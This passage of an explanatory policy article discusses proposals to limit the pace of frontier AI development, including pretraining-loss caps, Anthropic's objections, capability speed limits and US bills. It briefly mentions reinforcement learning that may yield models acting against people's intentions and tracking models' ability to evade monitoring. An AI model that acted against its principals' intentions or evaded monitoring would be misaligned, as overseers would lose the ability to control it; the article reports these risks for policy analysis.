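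But developers might reach each new limit quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing organization METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would have lasted more than two years at the old rate. At the new rate it would last about four months, and developers would then have to stop unless their safeguards had improved as fast as their models.

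### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

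| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.)

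Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers another estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov studied reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best of these models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning once pretraining was capped.

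Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). They could change the training method or the test format so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors with access to the training code would catch that trick, but they might struggle if a company changed how it divides text into tokens and had a plausible technical reason.

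The last objection is the most serious because, if it is right, the limit could do harm as well as being incomplete. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This evidence is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic.

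Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on perplexity, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think companies could add limits on later training once a first standard existed. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that nobody could yet apply to the largest models. Breakout time would then shrink for as long as the limit held, and capability could jump if somebody stole the methods or a company broke the agreement. They would therefore also limit research into pretraining methods, though such limits are much harder to enforce.

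Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, but testing the first two requires a trained model.

### Easier agreements give less warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that prompted the September endorsements, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder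 still.

Amodei ranks agreements from easiest to hardest to sign, and the ranking moves back along the chain from behavior to the finished model and then to the research that produces the next one. The easiest agreement to sign therefore gives the least warning. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI development to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't measure how fast a company's models are improving.

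One advantage of a speed limit over a fixed limit is that nobody has to know in advance which level of capability is dangerous. If models may gain only 10 points a year on an agreed index, safety researchers get six months for every 5 points, whichever level turns out to be dangerous. Models would still reach that level eventually.

Amodei repeated the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists speed limits among five principles for American legislation. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

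A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Two other bills would do less to restrict development before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer.

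Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would fall by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open mathematical problems.

### What inspectors would have to see

| Limit | Stage it applies to | Earliest sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing | Use of the data center | Chips doing unreported work |
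| Nine-month rule | Research before the next training run | A new model working on AI research |
| Perplexity | Training run | Loss falls below the limit |
| Overall capability | Finished model | A test result |
| Ban on dangerous uses | Behavior | The act itself |

Limits on capability restrict far fewer harmless projects than limits on hardware. A weather model can use as much computing as its owner likes without getting better at AI research, so it needs no exemption. The 70 percent share would even help ordinary users, since it reserves most of a company's chips for them. These limits would mainly burden researchers at a handful of companies, including some whose work is harmless.

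But nearly all the evidence is on the companies' own computers. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The Rupture Brief notes, however, that neither of OpenAI's November essays names an outside verifier. If officials had only self-reported losses, they would be relying on the developers' word, as they already do for training compute.

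Foreign competition also restricts how long a purely American limit could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead China's by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore keep such a limit for about a year before losing its lead.

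A limit on capability would keep its meaning as training methods improve, but enforcement would gradually weaken because more organizations would need inspectors. A covert project would have no inspectors. Officials would still need a register of chips to know which companies and buildings to inspect.
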